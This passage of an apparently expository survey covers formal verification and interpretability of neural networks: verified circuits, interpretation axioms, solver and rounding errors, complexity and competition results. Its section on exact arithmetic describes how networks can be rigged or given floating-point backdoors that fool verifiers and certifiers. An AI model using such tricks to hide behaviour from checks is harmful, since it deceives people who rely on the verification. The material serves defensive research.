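With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, because the method estimates the share from a limited number of runs. It covers stability, not faithfulness, so an algorithm that always returned the same wrong circuit would satisfy it. But in the experiments, the stable circuits were also smaller and often more accurate on unfamiliar images.

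### Replacement networks in language models

Ladner and Althoff also used a two-network encoding to prove their upper limits on the errors of replacement networks. Their query subtracts the replacement's output from the values it should reproduce. Adversarial attacks search for inputs that produce large differences, so the true maximum lies between the largest difference found and the proved limit.

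For the first layer of GPT-2, researchers proved that the error of a sparse autoencoder typically stays below 1 in every coordinate. An error of 1 is substantial, because replacing words with synonyms changed GPT-2's activations by about as much. They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the range of possible errors, which lowered the proved limit by about 90%.

Even after retraining, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features stay among the top 20 under synonym replacement. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. For each layer, the proofs cover a region built around activations from sample sentences, and other synonym replacements could produce activations outside that region.

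### Four properties of a transformer circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changes the model itself until a circuit in it is simple enough to verify. The two tasks are to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and to choose a square or curly closing bracket. Only the scores of the two candidate symbols count. A claim about a circuit has four parts, each over a fixed list of prompts:

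- **Equivalence:** the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in irrelevant content lead to the same choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which deleting it changes the circuit's choice.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if each number in the final hidden layer changes by up to ε.

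The first model had about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. Somani proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. With so few inputs, running the circuit on each one would establish equivalence. The solver is more useful for robustness, because infinitely many changes are possible.

A retrained copy of the model gave no verdict on robustness for half of the inputs. The cause was a normalization layer, which rescales activations and can switch between different linear formulas under small changes. Without this layer, each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the final hidden values, and the largest safe change has a simple formula:

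radius = (lead over the rival) / (sum of the absolute differences between their weights)

In the example network, which compares a single score with 0, the weights are −1 and 0.1. At (0.9, 0.6), the radius is 0.56 / 1.1, or about 0.51. The decision therefore stays positive as long as h1 and h2 each change by less than this radius.

### Rebuilding a circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Somani next looked for circuits in a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. This model already differed from GPT-2, because it used functions that are easier to verify and had no normalization layers. In each of three rounds, the search selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts:

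| Round | Quote circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 2 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 3 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The bracket circuit in the third round had 340 connections and included all 144 heads, so it was exact but hardly narrowed down where the computation happens. The quote circuit had only 17 connections. Both tasks involve finding an opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference probably comes from how the model distributes the computation. The near misses also show that an exact result on the selection set guarantees little, since a single new prompt was enough to refute some of the circuits.

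Somani therefore built a circuit that could be verified. The procedure replaced the attention patterns of two heads in the quote circuit with short programs, which choose where to read based only on the symbols and their positions. It then froze the rest of the model and trained only the weights that these two heads use to read and write information. One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections:

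embedding → first feed-forward layer → program head → scores

This circuit has all four properties on 1,280 prompts. Deleting any one of its connections changes the choice on 640 of the prompts, and every choice is robust for ε = 0.01. The proofs took 67 seconds in total. For each prompt, the program's selection and the state of every unit are known, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic and the solver does not need to search.

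The proof covers the circuit in the rebuilt model and does not show that the original heads worked like the programs. Before installing any programs, Somani removed both selected heads, and the model still made 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correctly, so it evidently had another way to solve the task. Removing the whole selected circuit left 710 correct decisions, compared with 640 for guessing, so the circuit contained relevant computation.

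Retraining the whole model after installing the programs made this problem worse. The model became correct on every prompt, but it stayed correct when both programs were removed. Freezing the other weights prevents training from creating such a bypass, because without the programs the model behaves exactly as it did before training. Freezing doesn't remove the bypass that was already there. The proof of edge necessity therefore applies only inside the circuit, and the full model can still make most of the decisions without the circuit.

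The 1,280 prompts include every prompt used to build and calibrate the circuit, so the result is not evidence that the circuit is accurate on new prompts. The solver found a counterexample among short artificial inputs outside the list. The bracket task has no verified circuit at this scale.

### Checking an explanation through a surrogate

Another method checks a proposed explanation of the model without changing the model. Somani trains a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to reproduce a circuit's decisions on a limited set of abstract inputs. A search then finds a short program that might describe the circuit, and a solver looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagree.

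For a quote-tracking circuit, the proposed program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample, `!"!`. The circuit and its surrogate chose a single quotation mark for this input, whereas the program chose a double one. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agree on every input in the set.

Such a proof is about the surrogate and applies to the circuit only if the two agree on every input in the same set, which requires a separate exhaustive check. The counterexample rules out only the kind of program the search considered, so a more flexible program might still describe the quote circuit.

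### Axioms for a mechanistic interpretation

A program can give the right outputs and still describe the network's intermediate steps wrongly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for checking both the outputs and the intermediate steps. It divides the network into stages and requires the program to have a matching step for each. An abstraction function translates activations into the program's symbols, much as a probe does, and a concretization function translates symbols back into activations.

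There are four main axioms, and each must hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

1. **Prefix equivalence:** when the network and the program both run from the start, their intermediate results match after each stage.
2. **Component equivalence:** a single program step, given the network's translated activations, matches the network's next stage.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all the network's stages up to some point with program steps does not change the final output.
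4. **Component replaceability:** replacing a single stage does not change the final output.

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors in each step can add up. According to Palumbo and colleagues, earlier frameworks such as causal abstraction and causal scrubbing mainly compare outputs after interventions and usually don't directly check whether the internal states match.

For the example network, an interpretation could first test whether x1 is above 0.25 and then output "positive" if it is. The abstraction function can recover the result of that test from the hidden layer by checking whether h1 is below 0.5, which is always accurate. The interpretation's final decision matches the network's on 97.5% of the domain, so the interpretation can satisfy the axioms with ε = 0.025. A solver checking whether the decisions always match would again find (0.22, 1) as a counterexample.

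Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from test inputs and calculate an upper confidence limit for it instead of proving a bound. This takes much less computation than verification, but the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Their main example is a small transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables are satisfiable. They concluded that its first layer groups the symbols into clauses and its second layer tests different assignments.

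The clauses matched on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas, which gives an upper limit of 0.004% for the error rate. In the second layer, 34 units respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of these units. The simpler one predicts that a unit is on if any assignment from a certain list satisfies the formula, while the other uses decision trees:

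| Description of the units | Limit on errors in internal states | Limit on errors in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A comparison of outputs alone would favour the lists, although they describe the units' behaviour less accurately.

These results also depend on when two internal states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing interpretation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The interpretation matched perfectly when they treated two states in its second stage as equal if both had the same effect on the final result. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the error limit rose to 100%. They acknowledge that the first, looser definition makes the axioms less able to validate internal behaviour, since it ignores any difference that doesn't affect the output.

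## What a proof establishes and what it leaves unproved

An interpretation of a transformer can pass or fail depending on how we define equality between two internal states, and proofs depend on such choices too. A solver determines only whether the formula it is given can be satisfied, but people want to draw conclusions about a network in use.

Advocates of verified explanations argue from the failures of other methods. Marques-Silva argues that explanation methods without a basis in logic can "produce erroneous results", and that rigour is paramount when the stakes are high. Bassan makes a similar point in *Formal XAI*, a talk on provable explanations: "If we can't trust the explainer, we can't trust the model." Two results support this concern. In the example network, the gradient at (0.9, 0.6) assigns no importance to the one feature that guarantees the decision. On MNIST, only a quarter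 of the Anchors explanations that Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked were sufficient.

It seems to follow that verified answers deserve more trust than saliency maps or probe scores. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The formula expresses the question people meant.
2. The domain contains the inputs that matter.
3. The encoded network is the one that runs.
4. The solver is correct.
5. A true formal statement gives a person understanding.

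### Whether the formula expresses the question

A small slip in a query can produce a proof of nothing. Suppose someone wants to prove that every input with x1 between 0.3 and 0.7 is positive, but swaps the two limits:

x1 ≥ 0.7 and x1 ≤ 0.3 and y ≤ 0

No number meets the first two conditions, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network, including one that never gives a positive decision. A simple safeguard is to check that the query is satisfiable without "y ≤ 0".

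Other mismatches are harder to notice. The example network classifies (0.1, 0) as negative, and {x1} is a sufficient explanation because the score is at most −0.2 whenever x1 is 0.1. But a loan applicant who asks why the bank refused may want to know what to change, and the set {x1} doesn't show which way to change x1 or by how much. Raising x1 to 0.26 would reverse the decision, but lowering it to 0.05 would not. The explanation is correct, but the earlier query about the smallest change that makes this decision positive would be more useful to the applicant.

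Critics can object that a precise answer to the wrong question is worse than a vague one, because the word "proved" discourages people from looking further. This risk is greatest for concepts that no formula defines, such as "stop sign", because the query has to use a stand-in for the concept.

Anyone can read a formula and dispute it, so writing a question as a formula makes mistakes easier to find, though someone still has to look for them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and they call for specific hypotheses that evidence could refute. A query meets this demand because a single witness refutes the claim behind it. A saliency map meets it only if someone first decides what the map is supposed to predict.

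### Inputs that never occur

A solver checks every input in the domain, including unrealistic ones. Suppose that x1 and x2 are related measurements that never differ by more than 0.3 in practice. To explain the positive decision on (0.9, 0.6), the deletion algorithm might first try to free x1. The solver finds the counterexample (0, 0.6), so the algorithm keeps x1 fixed. It then frees x2, which leaves the explanation {x1}. But in practice x1 is at least 0.3 when x2 = 0.6, and that is enough for a positive decision, so the algorithm kept x1 only because of inputs that never occur.

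Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, describe the same problem for a model that tells images of a 0 from images of a 1. A set of pixels may guarantee the class for every real 0 or 1 but fail because the free pixels could form part of a cat. Their remedy is a detector π, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set S is then sufficient if

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S and π(x) = 1, then f(x) = c

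Restricting a query to inputs that the detector π accepts adds the condition π(x) = 1. If π accepts exactly the inputs where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.3, the deletion algorithm can free x1, so it returns {x2}.

The new explanation can mislead in a different way, by suggesting that x2 is the network's reason for the decision. The network hardly uses x2, which adds at most 0.1 to the score. Fixing x2 guarantees the decision only because realistic inputs with x2 = 0.6 also have a high enough x1. If that relationship between x1 and x2 no longer held, the guarantee would not hold either.

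A detector can also make explanations much harder to compute. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a question about a model combined with a detector is at least as hard as the same question about the detector alone. They give results for decision diagrams, a generalization of decision trees, with a neural network as the detector:

| Question | Without a detector | With a neural network as detector |
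|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient explanation with at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free features alter the decision? | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

The search for small explanations of neural networks is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which includes problems of the form "there is an X such that, for all Y, a condition holds". The class #P contains problems of counting solutions. These are worst-case results for yes-or-no features.

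If the model is itself a neural network, adding a detector of the same kind doesn't move the question to a harder complexity class, because one network can combine the two. The main problem is getting a good detector. Amir and colleagues point out that recognizing realistic inputs can be harder than the original task, and they treat π as an approximation. A solver is especially sensitive to the detector's mistakes. A single unrealistic image that the detector accepts can keep a feature in the explanation, and the proof doesn't cover any realistic image that the detector rejects. Probabilistic guarantees, which allow some exceptions, also limit the influence of rare inputs.

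A domain can also be too small. On MNIST, Geng and colleagues found that the usual regions around training images contained none of the test images. Probe accuracy, by contrast, is usually measured on realistic examples, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

### Exact arithmetic and the running program

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. In the example network, the exact score at (0.2, 1) is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0, so the class is negative. A program that evaluates this from left to right in double precision, the common 64-bit format, gets about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which makes the class positive. This happens because binary fractions can't represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, and the stored values are slightly too large. If the program adds 0.5 and 0.1 first, rounding happens to bring the score back to 0, and the class is negative.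 A solver can therefore prove that every input with x1 at or below 0.2 is negative, even though the program may output "positive" for (0.2, 1).

Such small errors matter only close to a decision boundary. For x1 ≥ 0.3 the exact score is at least 0.1, so an error of this size can't change the class.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can invalidate the results of a formally verified certifier. The certifier computes a limit on how fast a network's scores can change, and certifies an image if the predicted class leads by more than that limit allows the scores to change within a given radius. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at normally used radii found none.

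Murray then rigged the MNIST network by adding a million to the total of every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the scores hardly change and the certifier's calculation stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The rigged network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. For a similarly rigged CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

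An attacker can also hide a switch in the arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a unit that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding removes the 1. An MNIST network with a backdoor triggered by this unit had an accuracy of 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other.

Other switches depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and software. On the same graphics processor, one network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once. All eight verifiers in the study detected that backdoor but missed the one that depended on precision. They also missed a harder version of the order switch, which none of the tested environments set off. Szász and colleagues stress that verifying in exact arithmetic would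 not help, because the deployed network doesn't use it.

These were deliberate attacks, so rounding is a much greater concern when the user doesn't trust the network's supplier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that verifiers offer no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or weights if they ignore rounding.

One remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error and require a correspondingly larger lead. Murray developed such a method for fully connected networks. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the certificates that the attacks had refuted. It certifies almost as many images as before on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss.

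Another remedy is to verify the program code itself, but general-purpose tools cannot yet do this reliably. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, a verifier was correct on 11% of them, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. One of the test programs computes the activation function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

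A proof leaves more unproved about the original network when researchers change that network to make it verifiable. For example, Somani's proof for a model about the size of GPT-2 covers a rebuilt circuit, not the original. Saliency maps and probes have an advantage here because researchers compute them by running the original network.

### Errors in the solver

Verifiers are complicated programs, and it is hard to tell when they wrongly report a proof. The annual verification competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If verifiers give different answers, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

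*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides tests with known answers. It uses 26 small networks trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs while resisting adversarial attacks everywhere else. This left 206 counterexamples that even strong attacks did not find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases has a bug.

The tests exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. In one of its two modes, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported proofs for all nine planted cases on a network with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. NeuralSAT made the same mistake. Both used a library that computed bounds as if each pooling window started where the last one ended. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

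The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of 20 planted cases in small vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with the optimizer Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. None of the tested verifiers gave a false proof for the ReLU networks that had only fully connected or ordinary convolutional layers.

Tolerances for rounding can also let verifiers contradict each other. The claim that the example network's score stays below 0.00001 whenever x1 is at most 0.2 is true, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would turn the input (0.2, 1) into a counterexample, because its score of 0 is within that tolerance of 0.00001. One verifier could then prove the claim and another refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers. Since 2026, the competition has required counterexamples to meet the input conditions exactly. A counterexample that meets the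 output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

Programs that use solvers to compute explanations can have bugs. Marques-Silva acknowledges that formal guarantees matter only if someone can check these programs for bugs, and he cites work that found errors in publicly available ones.

### Proofs that another program can check

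Checking a witness only requires running the network on it, but checking an "unsatisfiable" verdict requires a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. For each final case, the certificate lists multipliers that combine the linear inequalities into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities contradict each other.

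For the query "x1 ≥ 0.3 and y ≤ 0", the tree has two cases. If h1 is on, y equals 2·x1 + 0.1·h2 − 0.5, and the certificate contains the multipliers 2 and 0.1:

```
2   × (x1 ≥ 0.3):   2·x1   ≥ 0.6
0.1 × (h2 ≥ 0):     0.1·h2 ≥ 0
add, subtract 0.5:  y      ≥ 0.1
```

This contradicts y ≤ 0. If h1 is off, y equals 0.5 + 0.1·h2, and applying the multiplier 0.1 to h2 ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.5, which also contradicts y ≤ 0. The checker confirms that "on" and "off" cover every possibility and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the multipliers.

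The checker can therefore be much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes checking certificates in exact fractions, so that users don't have to trust the solver. The main difficulty is the size of the certificates. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that Marabou's certificates grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Zhou and colleagues add that each proof-producing method works only with a specific verifier, so it can't be used to test most other verifiers.

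A certificate also doesn't show that the formula describes the right network. If the software that writes the formula translates a pooling layer incorrectly, the certificate can be a valid proof about a different network.

### What a person learns from a proved statement

An explanation's usefulness depends on the conclusions people draw from it. Someone who learns that x1 = 0.9 guarantees the positive decision on (0.9, 0.6) would probably guess, correctly, that (0.8, 0.6) is positive too. But a network that was positive only for x1 between 0.85 and 0.95 would have the same explanation, and the guess would be wrong.

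Explanations that cover whole regions avoid this problem, but readability and generality often conflict, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues. They suggest measuring readability by the number of terms, features or characters in a formula, or drawing the region instead.

However, a drawing can lose the guarantee. The example network makes a positive decision exactly when 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 > 0.5. A projection of this rule shows every value of x1 that gives a positive decision for at least one value of x2. The result is x1 > 0.2, which a reader could easily mistake for the rule itself, but the input (0.22, 0) scores −0.06 and is negative. A slice, which fixes x2 at a chosen value, is accurate but applies only to inputs with that value. At x2 = 0.6, for example, it shows x1 > 0.22.

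Length and appearance are indirect measures. A direct test would compare how well people predict a network's decisions with and without an explanation. Leavitt and Morcos describe two such experiments on saliency maps. In one, the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures, and in the other they helped only slightly. Formal explanations may fail the same test, since a statement can be true without helping anyone predict what the network will do. The most encouraging evidence for them is a single ACAS Xu property, which Gopinath and colleagues derived from an activation pattern and which was new to experts on the system.

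### The three methods compared

A correct proof rules out exceptions to the claim within its domain, and in this respect verified answers deserve more trust than saliency maps or probes. Certificates and limits on rounding error can make it more likely that the proof is correct and applies to the running program. But a solver can't check whether the claim and domain were well chosen, or whether people understand the result. People have to judge that themselves, as they do with saliency maps and probes, which give no guarantee even when that judgement is good.

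| Result | What it asserts | Over which inputs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast the score changes with each feature | One input and its immediate surroundings | A feature that guarantees the decision can score 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Each feature's share of the score difference from a baseline | The line from the baseline to the input | Another baseline can reverse the ranking or the sign |
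| Probe accuracy | How often a probe of a certain kind predicts a property from the activations | The test examples, and others drawn in the same way | The probe may detect something else, or the network may not use the property |
| "Unsatisfiable" | No input violates the claim | Every input in the domain | The claim or domain may be wrong, the running program may differ from the formula, or the solver may have a bug |
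| "Satisfiable", with a witness | At least one input violates the claim | The witness alone | The witness may be unrealistic, or rounding may change its class |

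## The cost of a proof

Finding a proof takes little computing time for the example network, since each query splits into two short cases. For larger networks, computing time often determines which questions we can answer.

### The work behind each answer

Computing a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The time grows roughly in proportion to the network's size, so users can predict it. Training a probe takes one forward pass for each labelled example, plus a regression. Once trained, the probe adds little more than a weighted sum per input.

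A verifier's running time is much harder to predict than that of a saliency method or a probe. It may settle a query in one round of bound propagation, or still be searching when the time limit expires. Answering one question also often takes many queries, such as one per pixel for a sufficient explanation. Hadad and colleagues' verified circuit searches took thousands of times as long as searches that relied on samples.

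Users must compute a new gradient for each input, but a single proof about ACAS Xu covers infinitely many flight situations and needs repeating only if the weights change.

### Why a query can take exponential time

The cases in a query come from undecided ReLUs, whose totals can be positive or negative within the domain. A query with n undecided ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. If n is 50, a verifier that settles a million cases per second could take 36 years.

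Good bounds avoid most of these cases in many networks, but probably no method can do so in all of them, because a ReLU network can encode any SAT formula. Take the formula from the first section, "(p or q) and (not p or r)", and write 1 for true and 0 for false:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − r)

The first ReLU outputs 1 if "p or q" is false and 0 otherwise. The second does the same for "not p or r". The score is positive exactly when both brackets are true, so the query "y > 0" is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. Longer formulas need one more unit for each extra bracket. If the inputs can be fractions, a few extra units can penalize them. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every SAT formula, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

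### Questions that are harder than a single query

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to explain different kinds of model with yes-or-no features. Their results for linear models and ReLU networks were:

| Question | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
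| Is a given set of features sufficient? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free features give a positive decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" answer has a short proof that anyone can check, such as a changed input that gets a different class. For a coNP-complete problem, such as whether a set of features is sufficient, a single counterexample is a short proof of "no", but a proof of "yes" may have to cover exponentially many cases. This is also why certificates for "unsatisfiable" can become so long.

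Finding a smallest sufficient set would probably remain hard even if a solver answered every query instantly, because the number of queries could grow exponentially. In a linear model, however, one can sort the features by how far each could push the score towards the other class, then fix them one by one, starting with the largest, until the remaining features cannot change the decision.

Similar problems arise with circuits. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and we test circuits on a single input with zero-patching. Each hidden unit then adds a fixed amount to the score. If the circuit only has to keep the score positive, we can again sort the units by contribution and keep the largest until their total is above zero. If it has to reproduce the score exactly, the contributions of the removed units must add up to zero. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero is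 the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study such questions in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They find that many are intractable for ordinary feed-forward networks, but some more modest ones are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a fixed list of inputs. The binary search for that circuit needs few checks, and each check takes one forward pass per input.

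Knowing a model's structure can also make a hard question easy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) asks when a system can do without an input for all its decisions, not just one. Checking whether one input can be removed is coNP-complete if the system is a compact logical circuit. The check is easier for a decision tree, such as the paper's example that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values.

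Eleven blocks are enough to preserve every decision of this tree on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are necessary over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Simas could establish this without trying every combination because each leaf of the tree assigns one class to every input in a box, so comparing the boxes that have different classes is enough.

### What worst-case results leave open

These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and training doesn't particularly tend to produce networks that encode difficult SAT formulas. The ACAS Xu networks have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, yet Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of them in 2017. Barceló and colleagues studied whether computational complexity matches the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't claim that complexity is the right measure of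 interpretability.

A tool called SuperSimple gives some idea of how often a hard search is necessary. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works, without ever splitting the problem into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that it came ninth of 13 tools, although the four below it were entered in fewer benchmarks. Its developer intends it partly for finding benchmarks that have become too easy.

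Worst-case results only partly explain why verification fails on large networks. Bound propagation avoids the exponential search, but its bounds can become too loose to prove anything, however long the verifier runs.

### What verifiers can take on in 2026

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with a total of 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks included:

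| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Convolutional, with residual connections | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Image generator plus a network that judges its images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

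These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a tool may time out on many of the instances. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks are large, but only five input numbers vary, each within a small range. For VGG-16, some properties allow a single pixel to change, while others allow all of them to change.

Of the networks in this list, the transformers are the most similar to language models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that their designers made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and simpler normalization than usual. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task is to prove that the predicted class stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

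Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, has about 8 billion parameters, over 100,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers. Open-weight models with about a trillion parameters appeared in 2025. Better tools are narrowing the gap, and they have become easier to build. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, but Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. Faster tools alone are unlikely to make proofs about whole language models possible soon, so many researchers accept a weaker guarantee or a more restricted network.

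SMUG encodes only part of the network, so it loses the guarantee about the decision. Merging hidden units keeps that guarantee but cuts the time by only about half.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

**Randomized smoothing** replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability p above one half. The smoothed classifier then assigns the same class to every input within a distance of

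σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 1,000 noisy copies of the input (0.9, 0.6) with σ = 0.2 all get a positive score from the example network, then p is at least 0.9954 with 99% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.52. An exact calculation shows that the original network's decision is safe up to a radius of about 0.68.

Randomized smoothing only runs the network forwards, so it works on networks far too large for a solver. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original, and sampling leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The circuit certificates of Anani and colleagues use a similar principle, with random subsets of examples instead of noise.

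Verification tools have also started to give probabilistic answers. NNV, which came fifth in 2026, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses samples to estimate the likely range of outputs. Its developers say this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, then reports "unsatisfiable" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

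**Certificates for sparse autoencoders** apply statistical guarantees to language models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measure how well it predicts the next token using the average loss in bits, where lower is better. The true average loss of the original model is at most

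loss with the reconstruction + change in loss + Δ·η

The change in loss is the average difference the reconstruction makes. Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, and η is the share of texts for which the autoencoder uses features absent from an earlier calibration set. All three terms come from samples, so the full bound adds a margin for sampling error.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the bound is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For Llama-3-8B, that loss is 17.0 bits, and the model's own loss is 5.3. For one of its last layers, about 5,000 text samples gave a bound of 8.2 bits, or 16.5 with an extra margin that covers every possible selection of the same number of features. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also passed. In Llama, the four earliest of the eight layers tested could not pass with the extra margin for any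 number of samples, because the reconstruction damaged the predictions too much.

This is a low bar. One layer of Llama passed with 450,000 samples, even though the model with the reconstruction agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. The certificate also bounds only the average loss, so it allows large errors on individual texts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say it doesn't show whether people can interpret the autoencoder's features. Measuring the model directly would give a tighter bound on its loss, 5.6 bits for Llama. The certificate is more useful for ruling out layers where the autoencoder is a poor substitute for the model.

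### Networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to keep the full guarantee but restrict the network. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the score is the sum of their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + …

The example network has this form, with β = 0.5, f₁ = −ReLU(1 − 2·x1) and f₂ = 0.1·ReLU(x2). At (0.9, 0.6) the score is 0.56. Freeing x1 can lower it by at most 1, and freeing x2 by at most 0.06. These maximum losses add up because each feature affects only its own term, so a set of features can vary safely if its maximum losses total less than 0.56. Only x2 can vary safely, so {x1} is the smallest sufficient explanation, and we can find it without searching through sets of features.

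*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. A verifier first bounds the possible loss for each feature precisely enough to sort the features. A binary search over the sorted list then finds a smallest explanation, and the number of queries about the full model grows logarithmically with the number of features.

On breast cancer data, the new algorithm took an average of 36 seconds to find an explanation, and the average explanation had 4 features. The deletion algorithm took over ten minutes and returned more than 16 features. On home-equity loan data, the new algorithm was slower than the deletion algorithm, but its explanations were again much smaller.

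Replacing each query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time for the loan data from 318 seconds to 7, but only 25% of the resulting explanations were sufficient. Sampling can miss narrow dips even in a network with such a simple structure.

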